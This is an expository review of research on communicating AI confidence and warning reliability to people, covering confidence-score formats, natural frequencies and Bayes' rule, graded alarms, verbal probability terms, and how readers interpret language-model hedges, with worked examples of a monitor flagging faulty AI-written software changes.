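In 2020, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy published a study of how confidence scores and explanations affect people who receive AI advice. According to Cao and colleagues, a confidence score in frequency format helped participants match their trust to the AI's reliability, but did not make their decisions more accurate. Better-matched trust can easily fail to improve decisions, because knowing that the AI is unsure helps only if the person has a better answer to use instead.

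Cao and colleagues compared the formats in more detail in their own experiment on skin cancer screening, submitted for publication in early 2023. They recruited 50 people without training in diagnosing skin cancer, mostly young and well educated, and taught them five warning signs. Each person judged 15 photographs, three of melanoma and twelve of harmless moles. They gave an answer and a confidence rating, then saw the AI's answer and gave both again. The AI was a small image classifier, far more limited than current general-purpose models, and it was right on 12 of the 15 images.

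Each participant saw one of four displays. In the table, "wrong switches" counts cases where a participant was right at first and then switched to the AI's wrong answer.

| Display | What it showed for one image | Did people switch more when the AI was more confident? | Wrong switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score | Only the AI's answer | No | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Raw percentage | AI Confidence: 82 | No | 12 of 24 (50%) |
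| Calibrated percentage | AI Confidence: 72 | No | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Calibrated frequency | Of 100 similar images, the AI would call 72 benign, and 51 of those 72 would be benign | Yes | 12 of 21 (57%) |

Only the people who saw frequencies varied how often they switched answers according to the AI's confidence. People who saw either percentage switched as if they had seen no score. The frequency display also limited people's confidence in their own mistakes. When participants and the AI gave the same wrong answer, confidence rose by 13.3 points on a 100-point scale in the group without a score and fell by 2.5 points in the frequency group. People did not report understanding the frequencies any better than the percentages.

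The evidence is weaker than the contrast in the table suggests. Each group had about a dozen people, and Cao and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each one. They found a relationship in one group and none in the others, but this approach does not directly test whether the groups differ. The result is promising but needs a larger trial.

### Why wrong switches did not fall

People shown frequencies followed the AI's confidence more closely but still accepted its mistakes as often as the other groups did. The small number of cases partly explains this apparent mismatch. The rate of wrong switches was 13 percentage points higher with frequencies than with no score, but the margin of error is about 31 points either way, so the true effect could be a moderate improvement or a serious deterioration.

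The AI's errors provide another reason. It made three, with raw confidence scores of 94, 82 and 64. A person could make a wrong switch only if they had first disagreed with the AI, and the accuracy figures for each image show how often that happened:

| The AI's error | AI's raw confidence | Participants who were right at first |
|---|---|---|
| Called a melanoma benign | 94 | 43 of 50 |
| Called a harmless mole cancer | 82 | 37 of 50 |
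| Called a harmless mole cancer | 64 | 6 of 50 |

Half of the 86 opportunities for a wrong switch came from a melanoma that the AI missed with a confidence score of 94, higher than its score on seven of the twelve images it got right. By the end of the experiment, only 23 of the 50 participants still classified that melanoma correctly. The AI's low score of 64 on the mole it misclassified could have been a useful warning, but nearly everyone had already made the same mistake.

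Following the AI's confidence more closely offers little protection against an error like that, and can make matters worse. The problem was the score itself, which did a poor job of distinguishing the AI's right answers from its wrong ones on these images.

### Does "51 out of the 72" mean 72%?

Cao and colleagues intended the calibrated frequency to give the same information as the calibrated percentage. The sentence expresses the right proportion in an odd way: 51 divided by 72 is 71%, close to the 72% on the other display.

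To build it, they imagined *n* images on which the AI gives the same calibrated probability *q* that the mole is benign. They assumed that the AI would call *nq* of these benign, and that *nq*² of those would really be benign. With *n* = 100 and *q* = 0.72, these numbers are 72 and 51.84, the second of which they rounded down to 51.

This would be correct for an AI that chose its label at random, calling an image benign 72% of the time. But if 100 images each have a 72% chance of being benign, a classifier that picks the more probable label calls all 100 benign and is correct on about 72 of them. The matching frequency statement is "Of 100 images like this one that the AI calls benign, 72 are benign."

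The extra step could change how people read the report. The sentence implies that the AI would call 28 of the 100 similar images cancer, so its answers seem to vary when they do not. The sentence also gives a smaller number. Readers may compare the 51 with the 100 at the start of the sentence and conclude that the AI is little better than a coin toss.

The smaller number also varies more than the percentage does:

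| Calibrated confidence | Matching frequency | Cao and colleagues' formula |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 of 100 | 36 of 60 |
| 72% | 72 of 100 | 51 of 72 |
| 90% | 90 of 100 | 81 of 90 |

Between 60% and 90% confidence, the percentage rises by 30 points, while the count of correct benign predictions rises by 45. People who looked mainly at that count would see larger differences between the AI's more and less confident answers, and might switch more selectively for that reason alone. The percentage displays showed only "AI Confidence" and a number, with no mention of similar images. Besides a different format, the frequency group saw a named reference class, a longer sentence and a wider spread of numbers, and any of these could have produced the result. A cleaner test would compare "72% of images like this one that the AI calls benign are benign" with "72 of 100 images like this one that the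 AI calls benign are benign".

### Adding a frequency to a percentage

*Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models* (Zukerman and Maruf, 2024) compared a percentage alone with the same percentage plus a frequency. The 86 participants imagined living in a retirement village where an AI predicted each resident's risk of heart disease. After reading an explanation of the prediction, one group saw only the AI's confidence, such as 90%. Another group also saw that the AI had been right about 180 of 200 similar residents. Participants rated how likely they were to accept the prediction, from 1 to 7, before and after seeing this information.

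The format made almost no difference. Ratings rose by an average of 0.15 points with the percentage alone and 0.10 points with the frequency added. The size of the number mattered more: across both groups, 90% confidence raised acceptance by 0.50 points, and 65% confidence lowered it by 0.25. So these readers responded to a plain percentage, unlike those in the skin cancer experiment. The tasks differed in many ways, but here the percentage came in a full sentence that named the prediction and referred to the AI's past performance.

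A third group saw both versions in turn. When asked which would help them make a better decision, they chose the one with the frequency in 90 of 116 responses and the percentage alone in 10. This preference is weak evidence of a benefit, because the version with the frequency always came last and contained everything in the other version, plus more detail. Zukerman and Maruf measured people's willingness to accept predictions but didn't test whether they accepted the right ones, so the experiment cannot show whether adding the frequency improved decisions.

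Their most useful result for designers is that the size of the reference class affected acceptance among people who saw only the version with the frequency. Acceptance rose by 0.43 points when the record covered 200 residents and fell by 0.23 when it covered 20. This reaction is sensible because a larger record gives a more precise estimate of the AI's accuracy. If the AI was right 18 times out of 20, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 70% to 97%. If it was right 180 times out of 200, the range narrows to between 85% and 93%. A "90%" alone doesn't show this difference. The effect did not appear in the group that saw both versions, so it needs confirmation.

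An actual count and a rate per 100 can mean different things even when the proportions match. "7 in 100" may be scaled down from 700 errors in 10,000 answers, or it may be a guess based on no record at all. A reader could easily think someone checked 100 answers and found seven wrong. A report can prevent this misunderstanding by giving the number of answers checked next to the rate, such as "7 in 100, from 1,000 answers checked".

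In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) still describe the evidence for using frequencies instead of probability scores as inconclusive. Their experiment, with 104 people answering customers' emails, compared decimal scores with traffic lights. The AI ranked eight possible replies to each of ten emails, and for two of the emails it ranked the right reply second. On one of these, 51 of 53 people who saw decimals found the right reply, compared with 43 of 51 who saw traffic lights. On the other, people who saw traffic lights did better, with 45 of 51 finding it, compared with 35 of 53 who saw decimals.

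The scores may explain the difference. Where people did better with decimals, the top two replies scored 0.50 and 0.24, and the traffic lights marked the wrong reply yellow and the right one red. Where people did better with traffic lights, the top two scored 0.57 and 0.43, and both were marked yellow. The decimals still ranked the wrong reply higher, while the matching lights gave people a reason to compare the two replies themselves.

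## Can a report make clear how often its warnings are right?

An overseer who sees a warning needs to know how likely it is to be right. Developers often publish the detection rate instead, which is the share of real failures that a monitor catches. Even with a 90% detection rate, most of a monitor's warnings can be false, because sound outputs usually far outnumber faulty ones, and flagging even a small share of the sound ones produces many false alarms.

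People easily confuse the share of threats a system detects with the share of its warnings that are right. *Knowledge translation of prediction rules* (Hemming and Taljaard, 2021) cites evidence that health professionals mistake a test's detection rate for the patient's chance of having the disease. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) gives the example of an airport scanner that raises an alarm for 95% of threats and stays silent for 95% of harmless bags. If 1% of bags contain a threat, only 16% of the scanner's alarms are real.

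### One monitor, worked out both ways

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 software changes, and 20 of them have a serious fault. A monitor flags 18 of those 20 and 98 of the other 980. A report in percentages would give a base rate of 2%, a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%.

To get from these figures to the chance that a flagged change is faulty, the reader needs Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The rule divides the share of changes that are both faulty and flagged by the share that are flagged at all:

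*P*(fault, given a flag) = (0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.10) = 0.018 / 0.116 ≈ 16%.

Natural frequencies give the same facts as counts from one group, split step by step:

```
1,000 changes
├── 20 faulty
│   ├── 18 flagged
│   └── 2 not flagged
└── 980 sound
    ├── 98 flagged
    └── 882 not flagged
```

The monitor flags 18 + 98 = 116 changes, and 18 of those are faulty, which is again about 16%. Of the 884 changes without a flag, 2 are faulty, or about 0.2%. The reader doesn't need to account for the base rate separately because the counts already include it.

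At the 2% threshold from the earlier example (a one-minute check against a fifty-minute loss), the overseer should check the flagged changes and accept the rest. This takes 116 minutes of checking and loses 100 minutes to the two missed faults, for a total of 216. Checking every change would take 1,000 minutes, and accepting every change would lose the same amount. The monitor is therefore very useful even though about five in six of its flags are false.

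A reader who thinks a flag means a 90% chance of a fault will still check the flagged changes, so that mistake can be harmless. The same confusion about unflagged changes wastes time. The monitor misses 10% of faulty changes, and a reader who takes this to mean that 10% of unflagged changes are faulty will check all 884 of them, which brings the total checking time back up to 1,000 minutes.

### How many people find the answer?

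In a 1978 study, Casscells and colleagues asked physicians how likely a person who tests positive is to have a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000, if the test has a 5% false alarm rate. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (Johnson and Tubau, 2015) reports that 18% of the physicians gave the right answer, about 2%, while 45% answered 95%. In 1995, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage tested a range of similar problems, stated either as probabilities or as natural frequencies, which are counts of cases. Nearly 50% of answers were correct with natural frequencies, compared with 16% with probabilities.

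Later experiments found lower scores but a similar advantage for natural frequencies. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) pooled 90 effects from 30 papers and confirmed the benefit. Their full meta-analysis a year later covered 226 performance estimates from 35 articles. On average, 4% of people solved problems presented as probabilities, and 24% solved those presented as natural frequencies.

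About three-quarters of readers still fail with the better format, which gives counts instead of probabilities. In *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (2018), Weber, Binder and Krauss asked 180 people to write down their working. Many turned the counts back into probabilities, which made the calculation harder. Weber and colleagues suggest that people stick to the method they practised at school, where statistics lessons mostly use probabilities.

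Skill with numbers matters too. Chapman and Liu (2009, *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*) gave 342 college students two problems, one about a prenatal test and one about drunk driving. Each student saw one problem in percentages and the other in natural frequencies, and took a short numeracy test.

| Correct answers (prenatal test, drunk driving) | Higher numeracy | Lower numeracy |
|---|---|---|
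| Percentages | 1%, 7% | 0%, 1% |
| Natural frequencies | 27%, 31% | 7%, 10% |

A common mistake was to answer with the detection rate. With natural frequencies, students also often divided the right number by the whole population, answering, for example, 90 out of 10,000 instead of 90 out of 189. In the software example, this second mistake gives 18 out of 1,000, or 1.8%, just below the checking threshold. A reader who made it would accept every flagged change and lose 900 minutes to faults the monitor had flagged. So natural frequencies can lead to a more harmful mistake than percentages do, even though more people answer correctly with them.

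Whether natural frequencies help can depend on the wording. *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers* (Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich, 2024) reports seven experiments with 4,909 adults, in which natural frequencies worked better than probabilities only after the researchers had improved the text. They replaced phrases like "12 of every 15 such women" with a full description of both groups, and introduced the false alarms with "In addition to those 12 women", which hints that the reader should add the two numbers. A monitor's report could likewise read, "The monitor flagged 18 of the 20 faulty changes. In addition to those 18, it flagged 98 of the 980 sound changes."

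Training helps more than format alone. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that 21% of 160 gynaecologists correctly worked out the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram, and that 87% could do so after learning to translate probabilities into natural frequencies. The skill can also last. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) reviews an experiment in which people who had learned to draw up counts kept their high accuracy for five weeks, while the accuracy of those who had learned the formula fell from about 60% to about 20%. Such a lesson is rarely practical for a patient facing one decision, but a company could reasonably give it to staff who read the same monitor's warnings every day.

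### Understanding a warning without heeding it more

People who work out how often a warning is right do not necessarily act differently. In *Do Different Mental Models Influence Cybersecurity Behavior?*, Brase, Vasserman and Hsu (2017) gave students problems about warnings, including browser warnings of unsafe websites. In the first experiment, with 274 students, 2 of every 100 sites were unsafe. Both set off a warning, as did 8 of the 98 safe sites, so 2 in 10 warnings were right. Across this problem and three parallel ones about other risks, 21.7% of students found the answer when given natural frequencies (counts such as "2 of every 100"), compared with 7.4% when given percentages.

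In the second experiment, format made no difference. Answers were correct 14.5% of the time with natural frequencies and 14.6% with percentages. Brase and colleagues had expected a smaller benefit from natural frequencies, because everyone now answered the same vague question about "the likelihood" that a warning was for an unsafe site.

Both experiments also asked students to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether they would heed or ignore the warning. Format had no effect on these ratings in either experiment, even where it had nearly tripled the number of correct answers. One reason may be that most students did not find the right answer in either format. Another may be that the right answer gave them little reason to change their minds. The chance that a warning was real was 20% in the first experiment and 50% in the second, and leaving a website is so little trouble that heeding the warning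 makes sense at either level.

### Two explanations for the benefit

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage explained their result with ecological rationality, the idea that people reason well when information comes in the form their minds are adapted to. For most of human history, people learned how often things happen by encountering cases one at a time, so they should find counts of cases easier than probabilities. Fenwick and colleagues recount Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's analogy of a calculator built for Arabic numerals, which can do the arithmetic but fails when given Roman numerals. Natural frequencies also shorten the calculation.

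The rival explanation, called nested sets, is that natural frequencies help because they show which groups are contained in which. The 18 flagged faults are part of the 20 faulty changes, which are part of the 1,000 changes. If this is right, any format that makes the groups equally clear should also help, even if it doesn't use counts.

Johnson and Tubau point out that both sides agree that counts are hardly better than percentages when they do not come from one group. For example, "20 in 1,000 changes are faulty, and the monitor flags 90 in 100 faulty changes and 10 in 100 sound ones" looks like a natural-frequency report, but the reader still has to multiply. A designer who only replaces each percentage with a rate per 100 will not get the benefit of natural frequencies.

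The explanations make different predictions about a report such as "1.8% of all changes are faulty and flagged, and 9.8% are sound and flagged". If the nested-sets explanation is right, this format should help about as much as counts, because the reader can add the two shares and divide the first by the sum. Ecological rationality predicts that counts will still help more.

Researchers have tried to separate the two explanations with problems about a single person who has, say, 3 "chances" out of 10 of showing a symptom. This wording keeps the nested groups but describes one person instead of many. *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science* (Brase and Hill, 2015) favours ecological rationality because of two findings. People did better with counts than with chances, and those who thought of the chances as counts did better than those who thought of them as probabilities. But people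 chose their own interpretation, so the second finding may arise because better reasoners are more likely to think in counts.

Other evidence favours the nested-sets explanation. In a training experiment that Fenwick and colleagues review, people learned equally well from chances and from counts. In the meta-analysis, adding a picture to a problem stated in probabilities raised the share of correct answers from 4% to 26%, about as much as switching to natural frequencies did. Supporters of ecological rationality reply that pictures of separate objects resemble the cases people meet in life.

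Both explanations support using counts from one group in a warning, and this agreement matters more to the person writing it than the dispute does. Neither fully explains why some people solve problems stated as probabilities while many others fail even with counts. Fenwick and colleagues argue that people learn various methods for such problems, and that natural frequencies make some of these methods easier for beginners to use.

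### Printing the answer

A report's author can avoid most of these difficulties by doing the division for the reader and writing, for example, "16 in 100 changes with this flag have a serious fault." Du and colleagues tested a similar idea with 60 students. The students used a joystick to keep a group of simulated drones level while an automatic detector searched the drones' photographs for people. They could look at the photographs themselves, but they lost control of the drones while they did.

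One group knew the detector's overall accuracy. Another knew its predictive values, which are the chance that an alarm is real and the chance that there is no threat when the detector stays silent. The last group knew its detection rate and the share of safe cases in which it stayed silent. Each participant worked with both a less accurate detector and a more accurate one.

| What students knew | Silent detector left unchecked (less accurate, more accurate) | Total score (less accurate, more accurate) |
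|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 47%, 80% | 10.6, 12.2 |
| Predictive values | 84%, 91% | 11.0, 12.2 |
| Detection and correct-silence rates | 38%, 60% | 9.9, 11.4 |

Students who knew the detection rate checked far too often when the detector gave no warning, which is the serious mistake in the software example. They scored significantly lower than the other two groups. The groups did not differ significantly in trust or in how accurately they found threats, so the predictive values helped by leaving students more attention for the other task.

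The formats compared also differed in the information they gave. Du and colleagues did not tell students the base rate, which is needed to calculate predictive values from a detection rate, although students could learn it roughly from feedback after each trial. The study also had no group without reliability information. Still, readers are missing the same information when developers publish only a detection rate.

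Simple error rates can also change people's verdicts. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes an experiment in which mock jurors considered a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When an AI system had flagged the bleed, 72.9% sided with the patient, but only 48.8% did so if they were told how often the system's alerts were false. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the share fell from 50% to 34% if jurors were told that 1% of its negative results were wrong. The experiment added information rather than changing its format, and the jurors were judging someone else's decision in hindsight, but they could use the error rates without any calculation.

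A report should also give the figure for unflagged cases. Hemming and Taljaard describe a rule that predicts which emergency patients will suffer a serious event after fainting. Of every 1,000 patients, about 36 do. At a low cut-off, the rule marks 460 patients as at risk and misses 2 of the 36. At a higher one, it marks 119 and misses 12. The share of marked patients who go on to have an event rises from 7% to 20%, so a reader who saw only that figure would prefer the higher cut-off without knowing that it misses ten more patients. They therefore recommend showing the full counts at several cut-offs to the people who choose one. An overseer deciding about a single change needs only the two results, 16 in 100 for flagged changes and about 2 in 1,000 for unflagged ones.

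### When nobody knows the base rate

The 16% holds only while 2% of changes are faulty. If the monitor keeps the same detection and false alarm rates but the base rate changes, the right decision can change too:

| Faulty changes | Chance of a fault with a flag | Chance of a fault without a flag | What to check at a 2% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.8% | 0.02% | Nothing |
| 2% | 16% | 0.2% | Flagged changes |
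| 20% | 69% | 2.7% | Everything |

Real detectors show the same pattern. *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers* examines tools for spotting AI-generated images of a common laboratory test. At most 19% of the tools' flags would be right if 10% of images were fake, and about 1% would be right if 0.5% were fake. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* estimates that when AI systems check scans of unselected emergency patients for brain bleeds, 40% to 50% of their alerts are false, and that a smaller share are false in groups where bleeds are more common.

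Developers often measure a monitor on a test set with many planted faults, because real ones are rare. If half the test changes are faulty, 90% of the example monitor's flags are right. Printing that figure in a report would mislead an overseer, because only 16% of the monitor's flags are right in real use. The detection rate and false alarm rate may be the same in real use as in the test, but the share of correct flags is lower because faults are rarer.

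The chance that a flag is right is even harder to estimate for rare or new failures. If a team checks 1,000 changes and finds no case of some failure, its true rate could plausibly be anything up to about 0.3%. With the example monitor's rates, the chance that a flag is right would then be between almost zero and 2.6%, a range that includes the 2% threshold. For a failure that nobody has seen, the detection rate is also a guess. An honest report would show the result under several assumed base rates, as Hemming and Taljaard do for a heart disease score, and identify which of those rates are based on data.

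### Warnings in grades

A single figure for all warnings doesn't show that some are more reliable than others. *A universal translator for AI scores* proposes printing error rates beside each score from an AI system that reads mammograms. In data from 130,712 mammograms, 907 of them with cancer, 99% of positive results were false at the lowest score threshold and 61% at the highest. A doctor who saw only a high score might not realize that most patients with such scores don't have cancer.

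Graded alarms use a few levels, such as yellow and red, to show how likely a warning is to be right. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) tested them on 44 students running a simulated chemical plant. An automatic system inspected 100 containers and raised 68 alerts. The students could not inspect the containers themselves and had to decide whether to repair each one. They had practised with the system and knew how often each kind of alert was right. A needless repair and a missed fault carried the same penalty.

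The number of errors below follows from the students' average responses and the reliability of each alert.

| Alarm system | Alerts acted on (chance that the alert is right) | Needless repairs | Missed faults after an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | 38 of 68 (43%) | 22 | 13 |
| Two levels | Red: 16 of 16 (88%); yellow: 12 of 52 (29%) | 10 | 12 |
| Three levels | Red: 16 of 16 (88%); amber: 12 of 18 (50%); yellow: 1 of 34 (18%) | 9 | 9 |

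Students made significantly fewer wrong decisions with two alarm levels than with one, and fewer still with three. Most of the improvement came from fewer needless repairs, and the difference in missed faults was not significant. The added levels gave students information that the single alarm lacked, so the benefit came from content as well as format.

The number of levels may matter less than where the cut-offs are set. Students with a three-level system acted on most red and amber alerts and ignored nearly all yellow ones, as if they had a single alarm with a stricter cut-off. In *Do we really need more stages?*, Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) tested such an alarm. It improved people's ability to tell real alerts from false ones, as the three-level system did, and led to the fewest missed faults of any system they tried.

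Ignoring yellow alerts made sense in the chemical plant, where acting was worthwhile only if an alert was more likely right than wrong. An overseer with a 2% threshold should check a change with an 18% risk, but may ignore it out of the same habit if it is flagged yellow. Each grade should therefore correspond to one of the overseer's options. With the figures used earlier for accepting, checking and rejecting, yellow would mean "check" and start at a 2.5% risk, and red would mean "reject" and start at 90%.

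## What happens when risk is put into words?

Verbal labels such as "rare" or "unlikely" divide risks into grades, much as yellow and red alerts do. But readers decide for themselves where each word's cut-offs lie, and these vary so much that two overseers can take the same label to mean very different risks.

### How readers turn a word into a number

*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviews 33 studies from 1967 to 2020. In 24 of them, laypeople assigned numbers to probability words. The table compares their answers with the meanings that the European Commission gives four of the words on drug labels.

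| Word | Average reading | Range of individual readings | Meaning on EU drug labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 84% | 20% to 100% | – |
| Probable | 70% | 20% to 100% | – |
| Very common | 60% | 5% to 100% | 10% or more |
| Common | 59% | 10% to 100% | 1% to 10% |
| Unlikely | 18% | 0% to 85% | – |
| Uncommon | 18% | 0% to 90% | 0.1% to 1% |
| Rare | 10% | 0% to 80% | 0.01% to 0.1% |

People's readings varied widely around the averages. At least one person read "rare" as 80%, and at least one read "common" as 10%. The average reading of "rare" was at least 100 times the official meaning.

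That mistake would waste a lot of time for an overseer with a 2% threshold for checking. Suppose a developer follows the drug-label scale and uses "rare" for 1,000 outputs that each have a 0.05% risk of a fault. An overseer who reads "rare" as 10% would check them all, which takes 1,000 minutes at a minute each. Accepting them all unchecked would lose an average of 25 minutes to faults.

People also interpret the same word differently depending on the event it describes. Andreadis and colleagues found that people gave a "rare" mild event an average probability of 14% and a "rare" severe one 10%. For "common" events, the averages were 50% and 43%. These small differences may arise because people know that severe side effects happen less often than mild ones. Weber and Hilton, in a 1990 study included in the review, found that people gave the same word a higher number when the event was more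 common in general. An overseer could likewise take "a failure is possible" to mean a higher probability for a database migration than for a change of file name. If the AI system's choice of word already reflects how often each task fails, the overseer counts that base rate twice.

Words also differ in direction, meaning whether they draw attention to the chance that something will happen or the chance that it won't. "It is possible that this command deletes the wrong files" and "It is doubtful that this command deletes the wrong files" could both describe a 20% risk. But a speaker who continued the first sentence with "because" would give reasons to expect the deletion, while one who continued the second that way would give reasons not to. Teigen and Brun found in *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1999) that direction affects advice. People were much more willing to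 recommend a treatment with "some possibility" of helping than one whose benefit was "quite uncertain", though they assigned the two phrases similar probabilities.

Andreadis and colleagues cite a study in which polite speakers communicated lower risks than less polite speakers did. A reader who takes a polite warning literally may therefore underestimate the risk.

### Printing the number beside the word

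In *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, Vromans, Pauws and colleagues (2020) asked 141 Dutch cancer patients and survivors to imagine that they had colon cancer and were considering chemotherapy. Participants read about four side effects and estimated their own chance of each. Half saw each risk described only as "common" or "very common", and the other half also saw a count.

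| Description | Stated risk | Average estimate, word only | Average estimate, word and count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common (10 out of 100) | 10% | 67.5% | 33.6% |
| Very common (40 out of 100) | 40% | 74.9% | 53.7% |

People who saw only words gave much higher estimates, and their estimates for the two risks were only 7 points apart, when the intended risks were 30 points apart. With counts, the estimates were 20 points apart. An overseer with time to check only some outputs needs to tell the higher risk from the lower one, even if every estimate is somewhat too high.

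Oddly, people who had just read "10 out of 100" put their own risk at 34%. Most participants had already experienced fatigue, one of the four side effects, so some may have had reason to think their risk was higher than the average patient's. The word "common" may also have raised their estimates. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it had no group that saw only the count. Ancker and colleagues describe a highly credible experiment in which adding a word to a 1-in-X figure made the risk seem larger, but they found the evidence on combining words with numbers too inconsistent to support a conclusion.

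Vromans and colleagues also varied whether the description referred to people in general or to people like the reader, for example "men like you, aged between 65 and 69 years with advanced colon cancer". When participants saw only words, the personal version raised their average estimate from 65% to 70% for "common" and from 71% to 79% for "very common". When they also saw counts, the personal version made no difference. A coding assistant that warns of errors being "common in projects like yours" could unintentionally raise users' estimates of the risk in the same way, and adding a number might prevent this.

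### Words and intentions

Words also seem to affect what people plan to do. Ancker and colleagues found ten credible comparisons of how words and numbers affect intentions, and words had the stronger effect in eight. For instance, people were less willing to take a drug when they read that its side effects were "rare" than when they read the matching percentage.

The review reports this result inconsistently. Its abstract lists only the 1-in-X format, anecdotes and framing as having moderate or strong evidence of an effect on behaviour or intentions. But its results table grades the effect of words as strong, and its closing summary of the evidence includes this effect too, so the omission from the abstract looks like an oversight.

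The reviewers' strong grade is generous. Their own rules treat a mix of significant effects and null results as only moderately consistent, so eight positive findings and two null ones should earn a moderate grade. They were equally lenient in grading the effect of the 1-in-X format on perceived risk. A moderate grade would still have been enough to put verbal descriptions of risk on the list in the abstract.

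A larger problem is that the two groups in several comparisons may have believed they faced very different risks. These comparisons used the European drug-label vocabulary, so one group read "rare" and the other read a figure such as 0.1%. If readers take "rare" to mean about 10%, the difference in perceived risk could explain why the groups made different plans. To learn whether words have any influence beyond the number they bring to mind, an experimenter would have to compare "rare" with the number the same readers attach to it.

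### Do official definitions help?

Several institutions have tried to standardize their risk words by tying them to numerical ranges. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "unlikely" for at most 33%. A directive for United States intelligence analysts sets "likely" at 55% to 80% and "unlikely" at 20% to 45%. An error with a 7% chance of occurring would be "very unlikely" under either of these standards but "common" under the rules for European drug labels.

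A definition helps only if readers use it. Andreadis and colleagues describe two studies of the drug-label terms, with 1,053 participants in total. On average, 70% of participants gave a number outside the official range, and they made this mistake more often with the words for rarer events. Part of the difficulty is that the scale conflicts with ordinary usage. It labels something that happens to 2% of patients "common", but few people would call it that.

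The climate vocabulary is closer to everyday speech, but readers still misinterpret it. In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (2014), Budescu and colleagues found that people in 24 countries took the terms to mean probabilities nearer 50% than the IPCC intended. Their interpretations matched the official meaning better when the sentence included the numerical range.

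In *Verbal Probabilities* (2019), Wintle and colleagues tested ways of showing 924 participants the numerical ranges behind the probability terms used in American intelligence. Without the ranges, participants' interpretations matched the official meanings 32% of the time. With the range in brackets after each term, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", they matched 66% of the time. Neither a link to the full table nor a note that appeared when the reader hovered over the term substantially improved the match. AI risk reports should therefore repeat the range wherever a term appears, because readers will probably not consult a glossary at the back.

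In 10 of the 12 groups whose preferences Andreadis and colleagues compare in their review, most people wanted risks given in numbers, either alone or with words. Yet doctors often leave numbers out because they think patients dislike them. In one survey cited in the review, only about 35% of obstetrician-gynaecologists routinely used numbers when discussing screening tests.

When a report gives a numerical risk, adding a word can show whether that risk is high for the task. A 7% risk of error may be ordinary for a suggested headline but alarming for a command that deletes files. Ancker and colleagues found weak evidence that labels such as "low" and "moderate" help people distinguish between similar probabilities. They also describe an experiment in which labelling a medical test result "normal" or "positive" amplified people's reactions to it. A risk label reflects its author's judgement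 of what counts as high, so overseers with a different threshold also need the number.

### How sure a model is and how sure it sounds

Language models mostly answer in prose, so readers judge a model's confidence from its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well readers do this with GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which newer systems have since replaced. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Ordinary users don't see these probabilities. In the first experiment, 122 people read questions with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

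The researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The figure was between 75% and 78% for the models' own confidence scores, but only 59% or 60% for the readers' estimates. Most of the information in the models' scores about which answers were wrong therefore never reached the reader.

Readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, readers' confidence differed from the model's actual accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than those who didn't.

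In a second experiment with 179 people, each answer came with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. The wording strongly affected people's confidence, which was lowest after "I am not sure" and highest after "I am sure".

Explanation length also affected people's confidence in the answers, which was highest with long explanations, lower with short ones and lowest with none. For GPT-3.5, the typical lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words, respectively. The extra text did not help people spot errors. On the same measure as before, they scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that could be chance. A developer who asks a model for fuller explanations may therefore make overseers more willing to accept its answers without making them better at choosing which to accept.

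Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They went back to their existing data and kept only the cases in which "not sure" happened to accompany low model confidence, "somewhat sure" medium confidence and "sure" high confidence. In these cases, readers' estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

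Readers got better at telling right answers from wrong ones because the wording reflected the model's confidence score. They became less confident when they saw "not sure", and the matching rule put that phrase more often on wrong answers. The size of the gain in everyday use is uncertain, because nobody in the experiment used a system whose wording consistently matched its confidence. With practice, people might learn to rely on such wording more.

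Despite this gain, the matched wording did not make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Most of them lacked the knowledge to improve on an answer they doubted. An overseer who can look something up or ask an expert could make better use of the same warning.

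### Acting on "I'm not sure"

In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions in 2023 and could look things up. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers that the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot search assistant and attributed to a fictional system. Four of the eight answers were wrong. One of these three groups saw no hedges, another saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" on half of the answers, and the last saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

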